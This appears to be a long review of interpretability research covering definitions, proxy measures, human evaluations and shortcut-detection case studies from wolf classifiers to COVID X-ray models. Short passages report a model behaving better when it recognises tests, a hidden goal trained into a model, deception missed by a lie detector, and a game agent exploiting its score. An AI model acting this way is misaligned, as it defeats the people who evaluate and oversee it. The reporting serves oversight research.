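Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, asks whether a linear model is interpretable. He answers yes if the word means simple, maybe if it means able to give verbal reasons, and no if it means able to explain what its predictions depend on in the world. For a human decision-maker, the answers are nearly the opposite. He complains that researchers proposed technical solutions before anyone had defined the questions, and that papers sometimes offered only an appealing picture as proof of interpretability.

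### Explanations that nobody can follow

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, attribute much of the confusion to treating explanation, understanding and interpretation as the same thing. On the deductive-nomological account, one of several accounts of explanation they borrow from the philosophy of science, an explanation derives an event from facts and at least one law or law-like statement. For a network that classifies mammograms, the facts include the pixel values. The law-like statements describe how each weight acts on those values and specify that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction. A full derivation would take millions of steps, but its length would not make it invalid. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes a network harder to understand but no less explainable.

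They define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one, and interpretability as the ability to provide such an interpretation. For example, if an explanation of the mammogram network mentions a variable v, someone can replace v throughout with its meaning, "radiologically white tissue". Someone else might limit the explanation to a single patient, or approximate it with a simpler one.

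This account covers most post hoc methods but excludes some things that look like explanations. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and another, trained on remarks by human players, produces reasons for them. The reasons may sound plausible yet have nothing to do with how the first model chose. Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation to describe accurately what it explains, so an unrelated reason would not count.

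Some philosophers object that an account which leaves its audience baffled is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things without understanding them, as learners often do, although understanding something requires being able to explain it. The dispute changes little for a doctor who has to decide about a patient. A derivation with millions of steps is useless to her whether or not it counts as an explanation, and she still needs a way to judge which of two simpler versions she would understand better, which the definition does not provide. The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that pursuing definitions is worthwhile, since the underlying problems may have other solutions. Erasmus and colleagues accept that possibility but still want the terms clarified.

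### Is a general definition possible?

Lipton argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should specify what they mean. Researchers can then show directly that a model is transparent, but for a post hoc explanation they need evidence that the explanation achieves its objective.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who favours inherently interpretable models, argues that interpretability depends on the domain, so no single definition can serve all purposes. For example, a medical risk score may need to rise whenever a dangerous finding gets worse, or doctors will not be able to reason with it. That requirement would be meaningless for a program that sorts holiday photographs. Kevin Murphy goes further in a 2023 textbook, stating that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will.

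Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, disagree. They object that informal definitions give no guidance on how to build an interpretable model, and they offer a formal one, which they call inference equivariance. Let m be the model, let h be the user's own way of reasoning, and let τ be a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if

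h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x

On the left side, the user translates the input and draws her own conclusion. On the right side, the model computes an output and the user translates it. If both sides always give the same answer, she can predict the model.

In their example, a model receives two numbers, X₁ and X₂, for each picture of a zero or a one and outputs Y. The user translates X₁ as "one", X₂ as "red" and Y as "even".

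| Picture | X₁, X₂ | Model's output | Input in the user's words | User's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0, 1 | 1 (even) | Not a one, red | Even |
| Zero in another colour | 0, 0 | 1 (even) | Not a one, not red | Even |
| One in another colour | 1, 0 | 0 (not even) | A one, not red | Not even |

The two routes agree in every row, so the model is interpretable to anyone who knows that zero is even and one is odd. Under this definition, interpretability is relative to a user, and it comes in degrees because the routes may agree for some inputs and not others. The definition also implies that every function is interpretable in principle to someone with the right translation and knowledge.

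Barbiero and colleagues concede that nobody can check the property directly except in tiny cases. A black-and-white picture of only ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. This is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although they say it is more, but checking every version at a billion per second would still take about 40 trillion years. Checking a sample is not enough because, as with a held-out test, agreement on the sample does not guarantee agreement elsewhere.

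They solve this by compressing the input into a few concepts that keep all the information the task needs. With ten yes-or-no concepts, the table has 1,024 rows. They prove that such a shortcut is necessary and sufficient for checking the property in fewer steps than the full table requires, as long as the translation is sound. A translation is sound if the translated word applies to the same objects as the original. For example, "red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". The guarantee then extends to every picture to which the model assigns the same concepts. But a neural network usually converts the pixels into concepts, and checking the smaller table does not show that this network will assign the right concepts to a new picture.

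Even a sound translation can hide a misunderstanding. In another example, a model has one concept with the Latin label for "zero" and one with the label for "one", but the first responds to ones and the second to zeros. A translation that swaps them back makes every prediction correct. The developer cannot tell from the data alone that the labels have the wrong meaning, and so needs additional information, such as examples of what each concept should cover.

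### The proposal based on symmetries

The same group developed the idea in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). A symmetry here is a property that survives a transformation, such as the translation between a model's terms and a user's. The new paper treats a user's ability to predict outputs as necessary but not sufficient, and requires an interpretable model to have four symmetries:

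- Inference equivariance, which means that the user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- Information invariance, which means that the model keeps the information its task needs and discards the rest.
- Concept-closure invariance, which means that the model's variables have the same meaning as the user's concepts.
- Structural invariance, which means that the model belongs to a class of models the user can reason about.

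To illustrate the last condition, Barbiero and colleagues compare a student with a researcher. Their example model computes a probabilistic version of the two-test network's function, whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The student can reason only with weighted sums. If either positive test alone raises a weighted sum enough to trigger a repeat, two positive tests must raise it further, so no weights can make it fall again when both are positive. The researcher can also use terms like max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is h₂ in the two-test network. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. By Lipton's definition it would be simulatable for both, because the student can do the arithmetic even if she cannot see why it gives that answer.

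This definition is much stricter than the earlier ones. It rules out feature attribution, which all of Dhaini's interviewees relied on, because scores for individual inputs do not reduce the input to a small set of relevant concepts. It also rules out decision trees that work on single pixels, and models that find meaningful concepts but then combine them with an unrestricted neural network.

The table below applies the definitions to three models: the two-test network, the linear model with 10,000 familiar inputs, and a large image classifier whose developer supplies a heatmap.

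| Definition | Two-test network | Large linear model | Image classifier with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Yes | Yes, if someone can present it clearly | Yes, if people understand the heatmap |
| Murdoch and colleagues | No, if the clinic already knows the rule | Yes, if its weights give the audience an accurate insight | Yes, if the heatmap does so |
| Lipton: simulatability | Yes | No | No |
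| Lipton: decomposability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | No | Yes | No |
| Lipton: post hoc explanation | Possible | Possible | Yes, if it serves a stated objective |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for example one prediction at a time | Yes, if the heatmap accurately simplifies the full calculation |
| Barbiero and colleagues (2026) | Only for users who can reason about combinations | Only if a few concepts the user shares can replace the inputs | No |

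Barbiero and colleagues argue, against Murphy, that a single mathematical definition can allow for differences between people and tasks, because three of the four symmetries refer explicitly to a human user. They answer the objection that four symmetries may not capture everything by saying that researchers can add more. They also accept that the category theory they use is unfamiliar to many in the field, but point out that each condition has a plain-language version.

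The reply to Murphy is only partly successful. A formula can have the same form for every user, but it can't be used to judge whether a model is interpretable until someone specifies which models that user can reason about, and the 2026 paper assumes this information. For example, someone would have to test the nurses on a particular ward to learn whether they can reason about combinations of test results. Allowing further symmetries also weakens the claim that these four suffice, which the paper presents as a hypothesis. The proposal is more useful as a checklist for identifying what a claim of interpretability leaves unproved.

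### Measuring interpretability with a proxy

To make a computer search for an interpretable model, a developer needs a number to optimise. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a common practice in which a researcher declares that some class of models is interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then presents an algorithm that finds the best model in that class. A sparse model uses few inputs. The developer might minimise

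prediction error + λ × number of inputs

where λ sets how much error one input fewer is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.001. Model A has an error of 0.100 and uses five inputs, two of which are composite scores that nobody on the ward can explain. Model B has an error of 0.095 and uses 12 ordinary measurements. Model A scores 0.105 and Model B 0.107, so the program selects Model A, although Model B is more accurate and the doctors would understand it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect such cases. They suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller but more opaque one.

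The number of inputs is a proxy objective in the sense that Doshi-Velez and Kim use to explain why people need interpretability. In their example, a clinical system optimised cholesterol because its objective left out adherence. Similarly, sparsity stands in for doctors' understanding because nobody knows how to express that understanding in a formula. If people cannot fully state what makes a system acceptable, there is little reason to expect that they can fully state what makes it understandable.

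Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend relying on a proxy for interpretability, such as a limit on the number of rules in a model, mainly after experiments with people have shown that it tracks understanding. But those experiments involve particular people and tasks. A limit of seven rules that worked for statisticians with an hour to spare may not work for nurses at a bedside, so deployment mismatch can affect a measure of interpretability just as it affects a model. A proxy is also hard to apply across different types of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few prototypes, which are typical examples that each represent a whole group.

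Murdoch and colleagues argue that if only a few factors matter, a sparse model can be more accurate as well as easier to read. In one of their examples, a list of seven if-then statements, learned from data on 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, predicts stroke with competitive accuracy. They warn against interpreting a sparse model's weights if small changes in the data alter which inputs it selects. Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity as a consequence of the user's needs rather than a basic principle, so it matters only where it helps a given user to reason. Their definition therefore leaves out sparsity, but researchers still have to find out what helps.

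Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team relied on a proxy of this kind in 2024, when it worked extensively on sparse autoencoders. These rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active units, in the hope that each unit stands for a concept. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team measured progress by the number of active units and by how closely they could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a lower though still substantial error meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few such units would handle unfamiliar data better, which turned out to be mostly false. The units were useful, however, for discovering unexpected things inside models.

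### Tests with and without people

Without an agreed definition, researchers can still compare explanations by their effects. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three kinds of evaluation and ask that the test match the claim in each. Someone who claims that an explanation helps doctors diagnose a disease should test doctors making diagnoses, or at least doing part of that task. Similarly, a researcher who builds software that gives homework hints would check whether students do better on a later test. Application-grounded tests like these give the strongest evidence because they measure the intended benefit directly, but they need experts' time, money and often ethical approval.

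Human-grounded tests use simplified tasks, which let researchers vary one factor at a time, such as how long people may look at an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose several designs. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to produce a different one.

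For the two-test network, suppose the explanation is "repeat the tests if they disagree". A participant who learns that the first test was positive and the second negative should predict a repeat. If asked how the repeat could be avoided, she should answer that one of the two results, no matter which, would have to be different. A forced choice would show only which wording she prefers, and she might prefer a pleasant explanation that is false.

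Researchers also use "simulatability" to mean success in forward simulation, which is how well a person or program can predict what a model will do when given an explanation. This is looser than Lipton's sense, because a participant can succeed without following any of the model's own calculations. The useful measure is the improvement over people who received no explanation, because a high score doesn't always show understanding. If a model answers "no tumour" for 90% of patients, a participant who always guesses "no tumour" scores 90% without understanding anything.

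People can also predict a model's output successfully from a false belief about how the model works. In the earlier example of two tumour rules, one uses the scanner's tag and the other uses the lesion, and each is right in 90% of cases at the training hospital. Suppose a doctor believes that a model uses the lesion when it actually uses the tag. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, she will predict the model's output correctly in 82% of cases. At a new hospital that assigns patients to scanners at random, she will be right in only half of cases. A forward simulation test would reveal her mistake only if it included cases in which the two rules give different answers.

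Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded tests, which involve no people, appropriate when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical. They want real tasks to determine which simplified tasks researchers use, and experiments with people to determine which formal measures researchers trust. Practice falls well short of this. Dhaini's interviewees named the lack of agreed metrics and benchmarks as a common problem, along with the cost of having people write reference explanations to compare against.

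### Judging by practical results

Since 2025 some researchers have proposed judging interpretability mainly by what it enables people to do. Google DeepMind's team abandoned complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim and now measures its work on what it calls proxy tasks, which are concrete problems in current models that stand in for larger goals. The team advises trying the simplest method first, such as changing the prompt, and developing a new technique only if that fails.

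Google DeepMind's team argues that useful results do not require a deep understanding of the model. Its leading example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was in a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model, and their best method used a signal derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that a core difficulty is checking whether such an intervention has changed evaluation awareness rather than produced a side effect.

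Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a more general standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call research actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions that they would not otherwise have made and that serve some purpose outside interpretability. They rate work by how concretely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. By these measures, the asthma rule scores high on concreteness because it led the pneumonia team to set aside its neural network, but lower on validation because nobody tested whether patients fared better as a result.

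Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, not only with each other. The AxBench benchmark, for example, showed that prompting and further training often control a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods do. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The standard for explanations meant for users is whether people make better decisions with them. Orgad and colleagues treat accuracy and understandability as separate requirements, since an explanation can describe a model correctly and still be unusable.

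Critics worry that task scores will displace understanding. David Bau, a computer scientist, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what it makes possible. Google DeepMind's team replies that a task can test understanding. In one experiment, for example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal had to find it.

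The reply settles the worry for tasks with a known solution, but a task score is still a proxy. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test made up of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people without saying so. Practical tasks still have an advantage over sparsity because they can show that a favoured method is useless, as happened with the classifiers built on sparse autoencoders.

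In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend a standard centred on understanding. They want researchers to evaluate a model's mechanism as well as its benchmark score, because models with the same score can work in different ways. They ask that claims about mechanisms be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that many current claims fall short.

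They illustrate the problem with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. If all the doctors in the data set were men and all the men were doctors, the neuron might represent "doctor" or "male", and no sentence in the data would show which. A sentence about a male nurse would, because a neuron that represents "doctor" should stay inactive. The translation score on the original data would be the same in both cases, but only a "doctor" neuron would mean that the model infers a person's gender from their profession.

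## How an explanation can expose a faulty model

Learning which signals a model uses does not settle whether the model is faulty. Someone has to recognise a signal as wrong, check that the model really depends on it, and decide what to do. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the behaviour to explain, such as one surprising output or all the decisions about one kind of picture.
2. Produce an account of that behaviour.
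3. Compare the account with what a knowledgeable person expects.
4. Change the suspected signal in the input and see whether the output changes.
5. Repair the model, fix the training data or withhold the system.

### What each step requires

People have time to look at only a few cases, and those cases have to contain the fault for their explanations to expose it. Suppose a misleading mark appears in a fifth of the pictures of some object. Ten pictures picked at random will all lack the mark about 11% of the time. If the mark appears in only 1% of the pictures, all ten will lack it about 90% of the time, and the model will look sound.

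To expose a fault in a model, an explanation has to be accurate and use terms that can describe the fault. A heat map can highlight a label in the corner of an X-ray, but it cannot easily show that a model responds to the overall brightness of the image, because brightness has no particular location.

Comparing the account with expectations takes knowledge of the subject, such as the doctors had when they questioned the asthma rule.

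Researchers can test a suspicion that a model relies on an unintended cue by changing that cue in the input. They call such a model a "Clever Hans" model, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. With a model, it is hard to change only the suspected cue. Any edit to a picture may affect the output, so a careful test also makes an edit of the same size to an irrelevant part of the picture for comparison.

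A repaired model needs to be tested on cases where the misleading signal no longer predicts the right answer. The original held-out test is unsuitable because the signal helps the model there. If suitable cases are unavailable, or if nobody knows what else the model has learned, the only safe choice may be not to deploy the system.

### LIME and the huskies

LIME, one of the two attribution methods that all of Dhaini's interviewees used, dates from 2016. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain single predictions of any model without access to the model's internals. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the original one near a chosen input. If f is the original model, x the input and G a class of simple models, such as weighted sums, the explanation is the member g of G that minimises

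L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For a picture, LIME divides the image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records what f outputs for each altered version. It then computes

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered picture and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches remain. The weight πₓ(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues simply limited g to a fixed number of patches or words.

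In an invented example, a picture has three patches showing an animal, snow and sky. The model's output for "wolf" is 0.1, plus 0.1 if the animal is visible and 0.7 if the snow is visible. A simple model that uses the animal and snow patches can match this exactly. If the explanation can use only one patch, and all eight combinations of visible and hidden patches count equally, keeping the snow leaves an average squared error of 0.0025, while keeping the animal leaves 0.1225. LIME therefore reports the snow. The one-patch explanation is easier to read but omits the animal's small contribution.

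LIME can fail if the model f behaves in a complicated way even near the input x, or if image patches cannot express what the model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection of patches would explain. When they tested LIME on simple text classifiers whose important words they knew, it recovered more than 90% of those words.

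"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) tested whether explanations help people notice a fault, using a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Its 20 training pictures were chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

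The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. The classifier had got two wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

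| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible signal | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of the improvement may have come from having longer to think, because the experiment had no group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The two mistakes were also strong clues, and almost half of the students had already thought of the snow. The researchers asked the students directly what the classifier was using, and answering that question is easier than noticing a fault unprompted.

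Another experiment in the same paper involved a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right on 94.0% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Researchers have since found similar formatting artefacts in data for language models.

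Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the problem and trained a second classifier on messages from which they had removed many of the misleading words. It scored lower than the original on held-out messages, at 88.6%, but higher on web pages about the two subjects, at 69.0% against 57.3%. Anyone choosing by test score would therefore have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning mostly chose the better one after seeing explanations of predictions on a few messages. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people had looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these messages without noticing the serious problems in the data.

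Crowd workers also repaired the original classifier by marking words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers then retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This repair was easy because each misleading signal was a separate word that a person could delete.

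### The source tag and the aeroplanes

Faults in image classifiers can rarely be repaired so simply, and finding one can require looking at thousands of pictures. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network and an older type of model, called a Fisher vector classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well on the held-out test.

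The researchers explained the outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the output, and a heat map displays them.

The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Editing the images confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" output but hardly changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

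People had found the tag by looking at individual heat maps. To search a whole data set, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect a few clusters. For the horse pictures it produced four clusters, of which one centred on a horse and rider, two on the source tag (in upright and in wide pictures), and one on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. Whether relying on hurdles is a fault depends on the model's use, because hurdles are good evidence of a horse in showjumping pictures but don't help identify a horse in a field.

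SpRAy rediscovered the tag and also exposed a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. After noticing this in the clusters, the researchers changed the padding method, and the network's output changed strongly.

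The same paper describes a fault in an objective rather than in the data. A network trained to play a pinball video game scored far above human players, but its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw the network nudge the table so that the ball repeatedly rolled over a scoring switch. A real pinball machine would end the game after a few strong nudges. The game's score was a proxy objective, and the heat maps gave the researchers a reason to check how the network was earning it.

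### COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the networks relied on a shortcut, because the groups had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. Anything that distinguished the sources therefore also predicted the diagnosis.

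They trained networks in the same way, with 408 positive images gathered from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the US National Institutes of Health. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models lost as much. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling did not explain it.

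After this test, explanations helped to identify the shortcuts. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges and the markers used to distinguish left from right, whose style differed between the sources. The researchers also trained image generators to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they often also added or removed markers.

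DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between positive and negative images to confirm that the networks used them. Adding a marker typical of positive images to a negative image raised the predicted odds of Covid-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. These swaps changed the odds significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

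A test at new hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, without the help of explanations. But the researchers found differences in patient position in both of their data collections. Such a shortcut, like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, can keep working at a new hospital, so a test there would not reveal it. The researchers concluded that hospitals should require explanations before using such models.

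People can look more directly for shortcuts they can already name. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest* examined the data without explaining any diagnostic model. It used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative cases, the data contain that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can reveal a problem before anyone trains a diagnostic model, but it would miss any shortcut that nobody had built a detector for.

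### Ranking concepts in multimodal models

Current systems often combine pictures and text. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that receive both and answer in words. The method ranks tens of thousands of words by how strongly the corresponding visual concepts affect the answer, rather than marking regions of a picture.

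A separate model first scores how well each word describes each picture, using the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the target model's internal activity that best predicts that word's scores. The method then calculates how much the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" would change if the activity moved slightly in that direction. It repeats the calculation on resampled sets of pictures and applies a strict significance threshold, because with so many words, some would otherwise pass by chance.

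The researchers tested visual concept ranking on artificial pictures, where they could control what the model learned. They trained OpenFlamingo-4B, a small open model, on pictures in which a feature such as a circle counted against an answer. In the pictures used for the explanation, the same feature went together with that answer. Visual concept ranking correctly identified the feature's effect on the model in 92% of 60 trials. A simpler method, which only checks whether a concept and an output occur together, was right in 18%, because it described the new pictures rather than the model. Both methods worked well when the training and explanation pictures were alike. Visual concept ranking failed on features defined by position, such as left and right, which heat maps show easily.

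Janizek and colleagues then studied a known problem in diagnosing skin lesions. When a prompt includes a few solved examples, some models become more accurate for patients with darker skin and less accurate for patients with lighter skin. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, another small open model, did this. "Tattoo" and "purpura", a purple discolouration of the skin, were among the concepts that most increased its "malignant" output. The pictures that best matched these concepts showed blue or purple ink marks, the same kind of signal that misled the skin cancer classifier D'Amour and colleagues cite.

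The new finding was that the model's reliance on ink depended on the prompt and the patient's skin tone. When the prompt contained no solved examples, ink mattered for both groups, but when it did, ink was no longer significant for lighter skin. The researchers confirmed this by adding coloured dots to generated pictures of plain skin. The test shows that ink affects the output, but not that it causes the gap in accuracy. Showing that would have required removing the ink from real pictures and checking whether the gap closed.

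The method also suggested that OpenFlamingo-4B gave lower probabilities of cancer for lesions on the face or scalp, which was less expected. Generated pictures of these areas did receive lower probabilities than pictures of plain skin, but this is weaker confirmation than the dots provide, because the pictures may have differed in other ways.

A person still had to work out what the concepts meant. The one labelled "hair", for instance, responded more to scalps than to hair. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot use it on commercial models available only through an online service.

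### Repairing a known fault

Once people know that a model uses a spurious signal, they can choose among many correction methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five of them on image classifiers, using pictures that included faces, tissue samples from two hospitals and artificial squares. Delzer and Bender knew the spurious signal in every data set and had strengthened or added it in most of them, so the main comparison measures how well the methods correct for a known signal, not how well people can discover an unknown one.

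Most of Delzer and Bender's data sets had only 800 training images and 200 for choosing between versions of the corrected model. In the symmetric versions, the signal matched the correct label in 98% of images, so a classifier that used only the signal would be right 98% of the time on similar images. To detect such a classifier, they calculated accuracy separately for each combination of label and signal and averaged the four results. A signal-only classifier scores 50% on this average, because it gets two combinations right and two wrong. One uncorrected network scored 97.5% on images like its training data and 51.1% on the average.

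Two of the methods do not use explanation techniques. Deep feature reweighting retrains the network's last layer on a small dataset in which all four combinations are equally common. Group DRO gives more weight during training to the combinations the network handles worst.

The other three methods use techniques from explanation research. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that represents the signal and removes it, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates altered images that change the network's answer and has a teacher judge whether the correct answer has changed too. If only a watermark has changed, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label, which teaches the network to ignore the watermark.

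All the methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation need labels that mark which images contain the signal. Delzer and Bender tried them first with true labels and then with labels from SpRAy. The table gives their average balanced accuracies in per cent.

| Method | All nine data sets, true labels | Five data sets, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
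| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (no labels needed) | 84.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The methods that use explanation techniques did better on average, but the comparison favoured the winner, counterfactual knowledge distillation. Its teacher is normally a human expert, but here it was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse images from the original training, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. On most data sets it had only 32 images, and the network usually classified these almost perfectly already, so there was little left to learn from them. Both Delzer and Bender have co-written papers on the winning method. Even so, that method brought no improvement on one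 set of tissue images, and they could not find out why.

SpRAy was much worse at finding the signal. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine data sets, and even for those, Delzer and Bender usually had to draw the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the signal could have repeated their results. In the face pictures, SpRAy often grouped images by background colour rather than by gender, the signal they wanted. In the tissue samples, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images. The background colour and the bar may have been further shortcuts, but they did not test either.

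Choosing a corrected model was also difficult because, in most data sets, the images used for selection included only two of each rare combination, so a model could look repaired by chance. On one medical data set, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels lowered the network's score from 72.5% to 68.8%.

Developers can also clean the data before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks large collections of X-rays and suggests which images a person should review. This can keep a model from learning to use text annotations and similar artefacts, if the checks cover them.

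### Penalising a spurious signal during training

Another approach uses explanations while the model is still learning. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two classifiers together. One predicts the label, such as a dog's breed, and the other predicts the spurious signal, such as the background. At each step, the method produces a heat map for both and penalises the first classifier if the two maps overlap. The quantity that training minimises is

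label error + λ₁ × background error + λ₂ × overlap of the heat maps

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the added terms. If the background classifier depends on the snow, the breed classifier pays a price for depending on it too.

On a hard test with generated pictures of dogs, where the pairing of breeds and backgrounds changed after training, the best version of eX2L was right 66.3% of the time on the worst combination of breed and background. Ordinary training reached 54.9% and Group DRO 54.4%. On an easier version of the test, Group DRO did better than eX2L, with 90.3% against 88.1%. The eX2L result on the hard test had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across three training runs. It also depended on how the method measured overlap, and three of the five measures that Medina and colleagues tested fully did worse than ordinary training.

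Part of the benefit may have come from balanced sampling, which is a simpler change. eX2L samples every combination of label and background equally often during training, while the ordinary classifier sampled pictures at random. In a preliminary test on pictures of birds, the version of eX2L that later did best scored 85.7% on the worst combination with balanced sampling and 53.4% with random sampling. The main results do not include an ordinary classifier with balanced sampling, so they do not show how much the heat maps add beyond that. eX2L also requires a background label for every training picture, so someone must identify the spurious signal before training begins.

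## When explanations fail to reveal faults to their users

The case for interpretability is strongest when nobody has yet identified a fault or knows what the objective or the data left out. In many of the successful detections, however, the researchers already knew of the fault or suspected it. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained their wolf classifier to rely on snow, and DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut before they produced a heat map. In a stricter trial, called a planted-defect test, researchers build a known fault into a model and measure whether an explanation method reveals it to users who have not been told what to look for.

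### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and has to decide whether a hospital can use it. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the images.

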